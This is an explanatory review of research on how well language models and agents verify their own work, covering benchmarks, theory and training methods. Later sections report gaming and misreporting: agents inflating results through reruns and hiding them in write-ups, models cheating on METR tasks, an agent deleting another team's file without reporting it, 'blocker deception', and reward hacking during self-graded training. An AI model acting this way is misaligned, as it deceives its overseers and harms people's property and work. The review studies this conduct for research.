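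The 64.5% measures only whether a model corrects itself unprompted, because nobody asked it to check anything when the error was in its own reply. A model would naturally respond to a user's false statement but stop after finishing its own answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of its position in the conversation. Since every answer in the benchmark was wrong, the result for "Wait" shows only how well models detect errors, and GPT-4's record on graph colouring shows that a model can also object too readily.

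Most of the errors were also planted by someone else. In a further test, Tsui took errors that the models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, which is a lower bound on the effect of changing the author. The errors they still missed could reflect ignorance or problems that were too hard. The use of planted errors also explains how reasoning models can do so well in Tsui's test but rarely change a wrong answer in Kang and colleagues' study. A model often would not have made the planted error, whereas its own reasoning supports the errors that remain in its answer.

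There is also evidence that authorship affects how models judge newly written work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models rated code patches for correctness. Their ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly in a fresh conversation (0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but less well when the model had just written the patch (0.89 to 0.92).

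Both results suggest that an easy precaution is to show the model its work in a new conversation, as if someone else had written it. This removes the effect of authorship but doesn't correct any false belief the model holds.

### Picking the best of eight answers

A model can also review several of its own answers and choose one. *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) tested this on 86 problems from the AIME, an American maths competition. GPT-5.4-mini attempted each problem eight times. At least one attempt was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right answer on only 41.9%. Jain calls this difference a "self-verification cliff" and argues that it limits how far a model can improve by judging its own work. Using a stronger model from another family as the checker raised the result by 3.5 points, while using a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. Voting for the most common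 answer didn't help.

The paper also reports that when GPT-5.4-mini chose among its own eight attempts, it recovered 36% of the possible gain from having them. This implies an attempt picked at random was right about 35% of the time, so self-review helped here by around 7 points. The cliff is the part of the gain that self-review did not recover.

The sample is only 86 problems, so 54.7% is 47 problems and 41.9% is 36, a gap of 11. The stronger checker gained three problems and the weaker one lost two, and changes that small could easily be chance.

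The upper figure also overstates the model's ability, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the eight answers is correct, however the model reached it. A blind guess between 0 and 999 would rarely be right, but a model can narrow the range and then guess, or make two errors that cancel out. A careful reviewer should reject such a solution, but this test would count the rejection as a failure to recognise a correct answer.

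Jain's boldest claim is that the cliff "widens with capability". It rests on two models, both from the smaller and cheaper end of their makers' ranges, and on the absolute size of the gap, which can grow even as a model gets better at choosing. Suppose one model could gain 10 points from a perfect choice among eight answers, and its own choice captures 40% of that. The gap is 6 points. If a stronger model could gain 30 points and captures 50%, its gap is 15 points even though it chooses better. The share captured is therefore the fairer measure. The other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, captured 43%, which is too close to the first model's share to show a trend in either direction.

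### Can a second look add information?

Some researchers think the failure of self-review follows from information theory. Let $X$ stand for the question together with everything the model has learned, $A$ for its first answer, $R$ for its review and $Y$ for the correct answer. The model computes $A$ and $R$ from $X$, with some random choices that have nothing to do with $Y$. Then

$$I(Y; X, A, R) = I(Y; X)$$

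where $I$ is *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This is a case of the data processing inequality, a standard theorem which holds that no amount of processing can increase what data reveal about something outside them. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, draw the conclusion that self-review without outside information "cannot reduce uncertainty about the target", and that it amounts to generating the answer again.

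The theorem is sound, but it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. A maths question determines its answer, so such a reader would have no uncertainty left after reading the question. By the same measure, the model's first attempt adds no information either, but that is no reason for a model to answer without working. Real models have limited computation as well as limited information. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure that counts only the information an observer with limited computing power can use. By that measure, computation can create information. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which casts doubt on how far language models can improve themselves, accepts that more computation can bring out what the inputs already imply.

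Tao and colleagues' own experiment supports the same conclusion. They gave five models and a group of people the same questions twice, the second time with the earlier answer attached. On 709 multiple-choice maths questions, the models' accuracy barely changed (−1.4 to +0.5 points). On a task of guessing the star rating from a film review, all five models got worse. The people improved on both tasks, from 83% to 88% in maths. They had received no new information either, so the strict argument would rule out their improvement too. The experiment does show that these particular models, most of them from 2024, made poor use of the chance to review their answers.

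A narrower version of the argument holds up better. Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, starts from a blind spot $Z$ that author and reviewer share. The key assumption is that, once the answer $G$ and the blind spot are known, the reviewer's score $S$ says nothing further about whether the answer is right ($T$). It follows that

$$I(T; S \mid G) \le I(T; Z \mid G)$$

The review can reveal no more about correctness than the blind spot does. The same limit applies to any number of reviews together, so ten approvals from one model may provide no more evidence than one. This is a useful warning against treating repeated approvals as independent. But the result depends mostly on the assumption that the reviewer gains nothing from reading the question again, which is the point in dispute. Brilliant concedes that the bound is empty unless someone defines the blind spot independently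 of the errors it is meant to explain, and that the paper does not show it to be small in real systems.

Measuring how much an approval should raise confidence in an answer is more informative. An earlier version of Brilliant's paper shows that if a checker passes 99% of wrong answers, its approval carries at most 0.014 bits of evidence, enough to raise confidence from 50% to just over 50.2%. On Blocksworld, GPT-4 passed 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones, so its approval carried about 2.2 bits, enough to raise confidence from 50% to 82%. On graph colouring, its approval was slight evidence that the colouring was wrong. The same model reviewed work without tools in both cases, so a general law about self-review can't explain the difference.

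Checking an answer is sometimes much less work than producing it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 does. A proposed answer therefore helps a reviewer with limited computing power, even though 8,051 already determines its factors. *Mind the Gap*, a study of models that learn from their own filtered output, calls this difference the *generation-verification gap* and finds that it largely determines how much a model can gain from this training. SAT has a wide gap, and self-review did well there. The gap is narrow for a typical AIME problem, because the answer is just a number and the reviewer has to follow the whole derivation or solve the problem again. Such a review is about as useful as another attempt by the same model, and it tends to repeat any mistake those attempts share.

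## How much better stronger models check their own work

Besides rereading its work, an agent with tools can run the program, query the server or open the output file, and any of these may reveal something the model did not know. Stronger models should choose better checks and read the results more carefully, so the case for relying on them should be strongest when agents have tools.

### Replaying the first candidate

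Final scores do not show how well an agent checks its own work, because an agent can get the answer right the first time, or find a fault and still fail. Luo and colleagues therefore examined the point at which each agent first had a complete candidate solution.

The researchers ran each of the ten models three times on the 89 command-line tasks from the TerminalBench2.1 benchmark, which gave about 267 recorded runs per model. Three language models then read each record without seeing its grade. They marked the command after which a complete candidate solution first existed, decided whether the agent went on to check it, and classified the outcome of that check as an error, no error or no usable result. The researchers then opened a fresh copy of the task, replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point, and ran the benchmark's official tests on the result. The replay worked in 98% of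 cases. The tests showed whether the candidate was right, and the researchers could compare that with the outcome of the agent's own check and with the final grade.

The judges were told to look only at the first round of checks and stop at the first repair, so an error the agent found in a later round counts as missed. They counted a check as exposing an error whenever its output visibly contradicted the task, even if the agent did not notice. A low detection rate therefore means mainly that the agents ran checks that could not reveal the error, as when the shop's agent looked only at the top of its output file.

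### Detection falls while repair rises

Across the ten models, detection averaged 61% and repair averaged 49%, but the two rates followed opposite trends. The table lists the models by how often their first candidate was correct.

| Model | First candidate correct | Wrong candidates detected | Detected errors repaired | Final score | Wrong and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 24% | 27% | 27% |
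| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 72% | 25% | 38% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 33% | 46% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25% | 63% | 36% | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 71% | 31% | 45% | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 55% | 57% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 68% | 77% | 30% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 76% | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 75% | 79% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 71% | 78% | 21% |

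Stronger models are much better at repairing detected errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, turned about a quarter of its detected errors into correct final work, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so for three-quarters. Across the ten models, the repair rate has a 0.98 correlation with the final score. Part of that correlation is expected, because each successful repair adds to the final score and both depend on whether the model can do the task at all. The gain in repair is still large, and it supports the view that better models will help.

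Detection rates, however, fall with stronger models. Qwen3.5-9B's first checks exposed 70% of its wrong candidates, but GPT-5.5's exposed only 50%. GPT-5.5 produced only about 130 wrong candidates, so chance could move its rate by 8 or 9 points either way, and its gap with Opus 4.8 may be noise. Its 20-point gap with Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, is too large to dismiss as chance.

False alarms show no clear trend across models. In every model, the agent's own check failed to give a clean result for between 7% and 13% of correct candidates.

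When Qwen3.5-9B found no error in its candidate, the candidate was correct 30% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's figure was higher only because more of its candidates were correct to begin with. Its check was worse at separating correct candidates from wrong ones. Qwen3.5-9B passed 93% of its correct candidates and 30% of its wrong ones, so a correct candidate was about three times as likely to pass as a wrong one. GPT-5.5 passed 92% of its correct candidates and 50% of its wrong ones, a ratio of less than two.

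### Harder errors

Each model checked its own candidates, and stronger models' candidates contain different errors, so the results don't show that stronger models are worse at checking.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and run equally good checks, which expose 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. The weaker agent makes 60 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones. Its checks expose 54 of the obvious errors and 9 of the subtle ones, or 63 out of 90, a detection rate of 70%. The stronger agent makes 20 obvious errors and also 30 subtle ones. Its checks expose 18 and 9, or 27 out of 50, a rate of 54%. The stronger agent's detection rate is 16 points lower, even though its checks are equally good, because a larger share of its errors are subtle.

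An agent's working style could have a similar effect. An agent that tests each part as it builds removes the easy errors before it has a complete candidate, so they aren't counted, whereas one that writes a whole script before running it gets credit for detecting every typing mistake.

The falling detection rate therefore doesn't show whether checking improves, gets worse or stays the same. Finding out would require giving all ten models the same wrong candidates to check.

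### About a quarter of first candidates

The last column of the table avoids part of this problem, because it counts missed errors as a share of all candidates and not just of the wrong ones. Luo and colleagues do not report it, but it follows from their figures:

$$\text{wrong and not flagged} = (1 - \text{initial accuracy}) \times (1 - \text{detection rate})$$

For GPT-5.5, the share of first candidates that were wrong and not flagged is 0.508 × 0.504, or about 26%. All ten models fall between 21% and 30%, with no visible trend. On average, 77% of the six Qwen models' first candidates were wrong, compared with 54% for the other four models. The share that was wrong and flagged was 52% for the Qwen models and 28% for the others, while the share that was wrong and not flagged was 25–26% for both groups. Nearly all of the improvement in first candidates therefore came from making fewer errors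 of the kind that agents already caught.

The stronger models got far more tasks right, but their first check accepted as many wrong candidates per hundred tasks as the weaker models' first check. That is discouraging for anyone who has to decide whether to trust an agent after its first check.

Later steps removed some of these errors, and the final scores allow a rough estimate of how many. GPT-5.5 failed 21% of its runs. About 6 points of that came from errors it had flagged but not repaired, so at most 15 points came from errors its first check missed, down from 26. The same calculation, excluding runs that never produced a candidate, gives a maximum of about 13 points for each of the other three strong models and between 13 and 24 for the Qwen models. Stronger models may therefore be better at finding a missed error on a second or third look, but these figures are only upper limits,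 so they can't prove it.

Another weakness of the data is that all the runs used one deliberately simple harness. GPT-5.5 scored 79% in it, but 88.0% on the same benchmark in OpenAI's launch comparison for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to R&D World. A harness that helps a model score higher might also change how the model checks its work.

The labels came from language models too, with three acting as judges. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, each judge got the full set of labels right between 77% and 87% of the time. In about a quarter of all runs, the judges disagreed on where the first candidate appeared. A two-to-one vote settled most of these cases, but if the judges placed a candidate too early, it would look worse than it should and its errors would look easier to detect.

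Finally, developers have since released models stronger than any of the ten. The share of missed errors was flat across models up to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but a newer model could break the pattern.

### Do agents know when they have failed?

An agent that misses an error might still be unsure of its work and say so. Its owner could then review only the doubtful cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested this by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. Rabanser and colleagues scored these ratings in two ways. *Calibration* compares stated confidence with the actual success rate, so work that an agent rates at 80% should be right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is the share of success-failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score 0.5.

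An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings do not help anyone find the 20 failures. Another agent might report 99% confidence on its successes and 95% on its failures. It is badly overconfident, but its owner could find every failure by reviewing the tasks it rated below 99%.

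Calibration, an agent's sense of how often it fails, improved markedly in recent models, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination, the ability to tell which answers are wrong, would let an agent catch its own errors. It improved on τ-bench's simulated customer service tasks but not on GAIA's general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The difference between the two sets may come from the tasks, though with only two benchmarks this is a guess. A customer service agent works from written rules and a database, so it can look up whether a refund was allowed. An agent that took ten web searches to find an answer has no similar reference to check it against.

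Some apparent overconfidence comes from faulty benchmarks. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26 tasks, calibration clearly improved, because agents no longer lost marks for being confident in correct work. Their main results use only those 26 tasks.

Overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, even with models as recent as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. When agents repeated a task, they tended to choose the same kinds of action but carry them out in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning still affected many models' results, and the newest models showed only modest improvement.

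Rabanser and colleagues think progress has been uneven because of what developers have worked on. Calibration and safe behaviour improved noticeably while consistency and discrimination changed little, which suggests that developers trained for the first two. If they are right, the limited progress in discrimination does not show that models cannot learn it.

### Work without a test

Command-line tasks suit self-verification because an agent can usually run something to check its work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most evidence of agents' research ability comes from similarly narrow, easily verified tasks. When an agent can't run a check, it has to rely on judgement.

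*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgement in AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them alone, then revised their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and on which the researchers reported strong confidence. A model sees both proposals in a pair and has to pick the one the researchers preferred.

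Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers' judgments 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of about 10 points either way, so the test cannot rank the models, and Fable 5 may be only slightly better than chance. The standard is also uncertain, because researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions and filtering. Fable 5 reached 69% on another set of 74 pairs, in which the two proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues expect future models to close the gap. Because the models were not judging their own work here, the low scores reflect poor judgement of research despite their general ability,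 rather than a bias towards their own work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had models carry out a whole research project, rather than only judge a proposal. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were each asked to invent a way to improve a language model after its main training, with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen that method.

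On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the methods after similar training time and excluded gains that broke the rules. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. When progress stalled, the agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a high score. The records show that both knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention its reruns at all. Both agents described their methods in detail, although the methods had little effect, and hardly acknowledged the earlier work those methods were based on.

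Newer models still had the problem. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from the human paper, which was probably in its training data, but its write-up never mentioned that method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the human method and gave it up after several poor results. The change it presented as its main novelty contributed little to its score.

This evidence comes from a handful of agents working on one research problem, so it does not show how common such write-ups are. The agents had the information they needed to see that their results were inflated, but reported them anyway. Luo and colleagues' rates do not cover this kind of failure, and a better detection rate would not have helped readers of those write-ups.

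### Newer models and honest reports

GPT-5.6 Sol had already caused a similar problem for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of a skilled person's work. Sol often cheated on the tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, as it usually does, and over 270 hours when METR counted them as successes. The higher figure is beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR adds that the harness's instructions and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the model alone may not be responsible. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its documents for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes cheated and fabricated research results.

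The best evidence of improvement since then comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that began publishing a comparison of leading models in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its task in 0.8% of scenarios, against 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a large gap between models on sale at the same time suggests that a developer's training choices strongly affect how often its models cheat.

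An agent that does not game its task can still give a misleading account of its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the two GPT-6.2 models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested, so a low cheating rate in a test is somewhat weaker evidence of how the model behaves at work.

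Newer models also make fewer false statements. OpenAI's launch figures, examined by Fortune (2026), put the hallucination rate (how often a model states something false as fact) at 2% for GPT-6 Astra and 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had published 4.2% and 12.2% earlier the same day, and it kept changing the figures afterwards. Both pairs show a large drop in errors, but that isn't evidence that the model catches a larger share of the errors it still makes.

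The newest models have received some praise for their checking. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports that the developer Theo Browne, an early tester of GPT-6.2 Astra, considered it an excellent reviewer that finds problems other models miss. Browne also called the model's release OpenAI's worst ever. His praise is one user's impression, and a model that reviews other people's code well may still overlook faults in its own. Replaying GPT-6.2 Astra's first candidates, as Luo and colleagues did for GPT-5.5, would show whether the share of missed errors has begun to fall.

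## Training a model to check itself

Luo and colleagues tested ten models, and the more capable ones did not have a smaller share of first candidates that were wrong and unflagged. Developers can also train a model specifically to check its own work. If that succeeds, the check moves from the harness into the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts.

Developers mostly use two kinds of training to teach a model to check itself. In *supervised fine-tuning*, or imitation, the model learns to reproduce example texts. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own texts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

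### Rewarding the second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an early success in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They had a model attempt each problem twice, and between attempts they told it that its first answer might contain an error, whether or not it did. On a set of competition maths problems, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% right at the first attempt and only 41.4% at the second.

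Training the model to imitate its own successful corrections did not solve this problem. Second attempts still scored 14.2 points below first ones, probably because every example began with a wrong answer. When the researchers added examples that left a correct answer unchanged, second attempts gained 0.4 points, but mostly because the model had stopped making real changes. Training on a different set of examples, which paired wrong answers with right ones, brought a gain of 1.8 points. That model got better at correcting a fixed collection of first answers but worse at correcting its own first answers, which had changed during training.

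Ordinary reinforcement learning also failed. The model learned to give its best answer at once and then repeat it, which earns as much on the training problems as real correction does. The researchers' own method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the original model, so there are still errors to correct. In the second stage both attempts earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

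$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is ideally above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3 in total, two right answers earn 2, and a right answer followed by a wrong one earns −1, so a model could earn the most by getting its first attempt wrong on purpose. The trained model did not do this on the maths problems, where accuracy rose to 60.0% on first attempts and 64.4% on second attempts.

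After training, the second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points, whereas before it had lowered accuracy by 11.2. Nearly all of that 15.6-point change came from the model spoiling fewer correct answers. It did so on 1.4% of the problems, down from 15.8%, while the share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. Kumar and colleagues saw a larger increase in corrections with Gemini 1.0 Pro on short programming problems, where that share rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, though both models are long out of date.

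### Practice at marking answers

A more direct approach is to reward a model for judging its own answers correctly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each maths problem eight times, and a program marked the answers against an answer key. The model then saw a problem alongside one of its own answers and had to say whether the answer was correct. It earned a reward when its verdict matched the program's. Half the answers in each batch were right and half wrong, so a model that always gave the same verdict would be right only half the time.

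The table shows how accurately three small Qwen2.5 models then judged solutions written by another model.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check answers. That is clearly true of the two smaller models, but the 7-billion-parameter model improved almost as much at checking from learning to solve as from learning to check. The difference may therefore fade in larger models, which they lacked the computing power to test.

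Learning to check helped the models solve problems. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only to check averaged 38.4% on six maths benchmarks, against 38.9% for the one trained to solve. It also wrote about a quarter as much text. It did worse on some of the hardest problems, scoring 11.7% against 18.1% on the 2025 AIME.

The training data had a gap that matters for shared errors. Chen and colleagues discarded every problem on which all of the model's answers were wrong, because such problems were usually too hard for it. The model sometimes solved the remaining problems, so the training mostly covered slips and gave it little practice at catching errors caused by false beliefs.

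*SWE-Critix* (2026) applies similar training to coding agents. The model learns to judge the record of a whole run, and its accuracy at telling successful runs from failed ones rose from 57% to 78% on a held-out test set.

### Rewarding honest self-grading

An answer key is little use for proofs, where the conclusion is known in advance and only the argument can be wrong. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a model, the *verifier*, to grade proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier listed each proof's faults and scored it, and received a higher reward the closer its score was to the mathematicians'.

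The verifier could still give a bad proof the right score while citing faults that did not exist. The mathematicians therefore graded a sample of the verifier's reports as well. The researchers used those grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the listed faults are real, and added its grade to the verifier's reward. The average quality of the reports, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier's grade was also part of the reward, part of the rise may only mean that the verifier learned what the meta-verifier accepts.

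Next they trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier as its grader. When this model had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers then made the self-assessment part of the reward:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,m\,(1 - |s' - s|)$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself, and $m$ is the meta-verification grade for its self-assessment. If $m$ is 1, the possible rewards are:

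| Proof | Model calls it correct | Model calls it fatally flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |

Admitting a flaw always earns a higher reward than hiding it, and repairing the flaw earns far more than admitting it. But the formula does not reward a model for expressing doubt. If a proof has a 60% chance of being correct and is worthless otherwise, a self-score of 1 earns an average of 0.144 from the second term, while a self-score of 0.5 earns 0.12. The model does best by giving itself full marks, so this training can improve its verdicts without making its stated confidence informative.

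As the proofs improved, people found the remaining errors harder to spot, so Shao and colleagues began to label new proofs automatically. They ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to throw out invented faults. If enough of the reports with the lowest score survived, the proof got that score. If no real fault turned up, it got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and spot checks showed that they agreed well with experts' judgments.

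In 2025, experts graded the finished model's best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. The same model wrote and checked the proofs. When it failed to solve a problem, it typically identified the real faults in its own work. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to check its own reasoning without tools.

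The competition results also relied on a harness outside the model. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 reports on each proof, then had the model revise the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds were up. The model learned to check proofs in training, but the rule for when to stop was part of the harness.

### Letting a teacher take over

Agents also have to choose what to check and fix the errors they find. After finding that agents did this poorly, Luo and colleagues tried to train three Qwen3.5 models to do it better. The obvious method is to have a weaker model, the *student*, imitate recordings of a stronger one, the *teacher*, solving whole tasks. But the recordings show the teacher checking its own candidates, which contain different errors from those the student will have to catch in its own.

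In their alternative, *student-conditioned distillation*, the student works alone until it has a complete candidate solution. The teacher, GLM-5.2, then takes over in the same environment, instructed to test the candidate, repair any fault and test again. The researchers keep the run only if the final work passes the task's official tests. They delete the instruction, because the student will not have it later, and train the student to reproduce only the teacher's part. They also keep runs in which the candidate was already correct, so that the student can learn when to leave work alone.

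The table compares the two methods using the same tasks and number of examples. TerminalBench2.1 resembles the training tasks, unlike SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix faults in real software.

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Imitating whole teacher runs | Teacher takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench2.1 | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench2.1 | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
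| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench2.1 | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The new method raised the students' scores on TerminalBench2.1 by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Imitating whole runs raised them less and badly hurt their performance on the unfamiliar benchmark.

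Another experiment varied only which model produced the candidates that the teacher checked. Qwen3.5-9B scored 33.3% when the candidates were its own, 31–32% when they came from one of the two larger Qwen models, and 29.2% when they came from the teacher. This order fits the explanation, although scores varied by several points between runs.

Only part of the improvement came from checking. Averaged over the three students, first candidates were right 5.5 points more often, even though the students had imitated only what came after the first candidate. The net gain from later steps grew by 7.2 points, which could reflect better detection, better repair or both, so it is unclear whether the trained agents miss fewer errors.

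### The grader behind the training

All four methods use an outside check during training. Kumar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used answer keys, Shao and colleagues used mathematicians' scores, and Luo and colleagues used official tests. The model learns about checking from these outside checks, then works without them after training.

Training a model without any true grades can fail badly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. After 846 training steps, it was answering 0 to science questions regardless of their content, sometimes straight after working out the correct answer. Because all its attempts agreed, they all received full reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from the model's evaluation of its own solutions. Accuracy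 rose at first and then collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the model had found ways to get wrong solutions approved. Providing true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

So the outside grader may not have to do much. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) goes further and looks for conditions under which majority votes could replace true grades. It examines whether the errors in the votes share a component across a batch of problems. Scattered errors can largely cancel out in training, but correlated errors are a problem here too, because they push the model in a consistent wrong direction.

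*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, tried four kinds of grader for coding agents and concluded that no fixed grader stays effective as the model improves. One way to address this is to retrain the grader repeatedly, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does with its verifier.

### A limit on copying a harness

These methods teach a model to check its own work. A more ambitious aim is to train a model on records of everything it does inside a harness, and then remove the harness. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove that some models cannot learn to do on their own what they did with the harness, however good the training.

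Their example is deciding whether some sequence of flights leads from one airport to another, given a table of direct flights between $N$ airports. Inside the harness, the model only answers questions like "is there a direct flight from A to B?" by looking up one entry in the table. The harness keeps a list of airports reached so far. For each newly reached airport, it queries the model about direct flights to every airport not yet on the list, and it stops when it finds no new airports. This is breadth-first search, and it always gives the right answer after at most $N^2$ questions. The student must answer the whole question from the table without a harness.

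The proof compares three classes of problem:

- **AC⁰** contains the problems that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Looking up one flight is in this class.
- **TC⁰** also allows gates that take a majority vote of their inputs, which lets the circuit count. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a language model with a fixed number of layers can compute nothing outside TC⁰ when it answers immediately.
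- **NL** contains the problems for which a machine that guesses luckily can confirm a "yes" while remembering only a few positions in the input. For flights, it guesses the next airport and remembers just the current one and a count of flights taken.

Finding a route is one of the hardest problems in NL, so if a TC⁰ circuit could solve it, TC⁰ circuits could solve every problem in NL. Most researchers believe they can't, though nobody has proved it. If this belief is right, models of the kind described can't answer every route question on their own, but they can inside the harness.

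The theorem still holds if the student writes a little working first, as long as the length of that working grows only with the logarithm of the input length $n$. With $k$ possible symbols and $c\log_2 n$ of them, where $c$ is a constant, the number of possible workings is

$$k^{\,c\log_2 n} = n^{\,c\log_2 k}$$

The number of possible workings is a fixed power of $n$, so one circuit can check them all in parallel, keep those the model could have written, and output "yes" if any of them leads to "yes". This adds two layers, so the student is still in TC⁰. For an input of 1,000 symbols, ten binary digits of working allow 1,024 possibilities, but a thousand digits would allow $2^{1000}$, too many for this argument.

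### Same-size students in practice

Gai and colleagues also trained actual student models. In one experiment, a tiny model of about 680,000 parameters worked on Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes a box onto a target. With a harness that ran A\* search, a standard route-finding method, and used the model to choose which moves to explore, the system solved 99% of the puzzles. Student models of the same size, trained on records of these searches, did no better without a harness than the original model did. Longer training and twenty times as many examples barely helped.

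As the students grew to several million parameters, they went from 65 points behind the A\* harness to 13 points behind. With a second harness, which backtracked whenever a move lowered the estimated chance of success, the largest students overtook their teacher.

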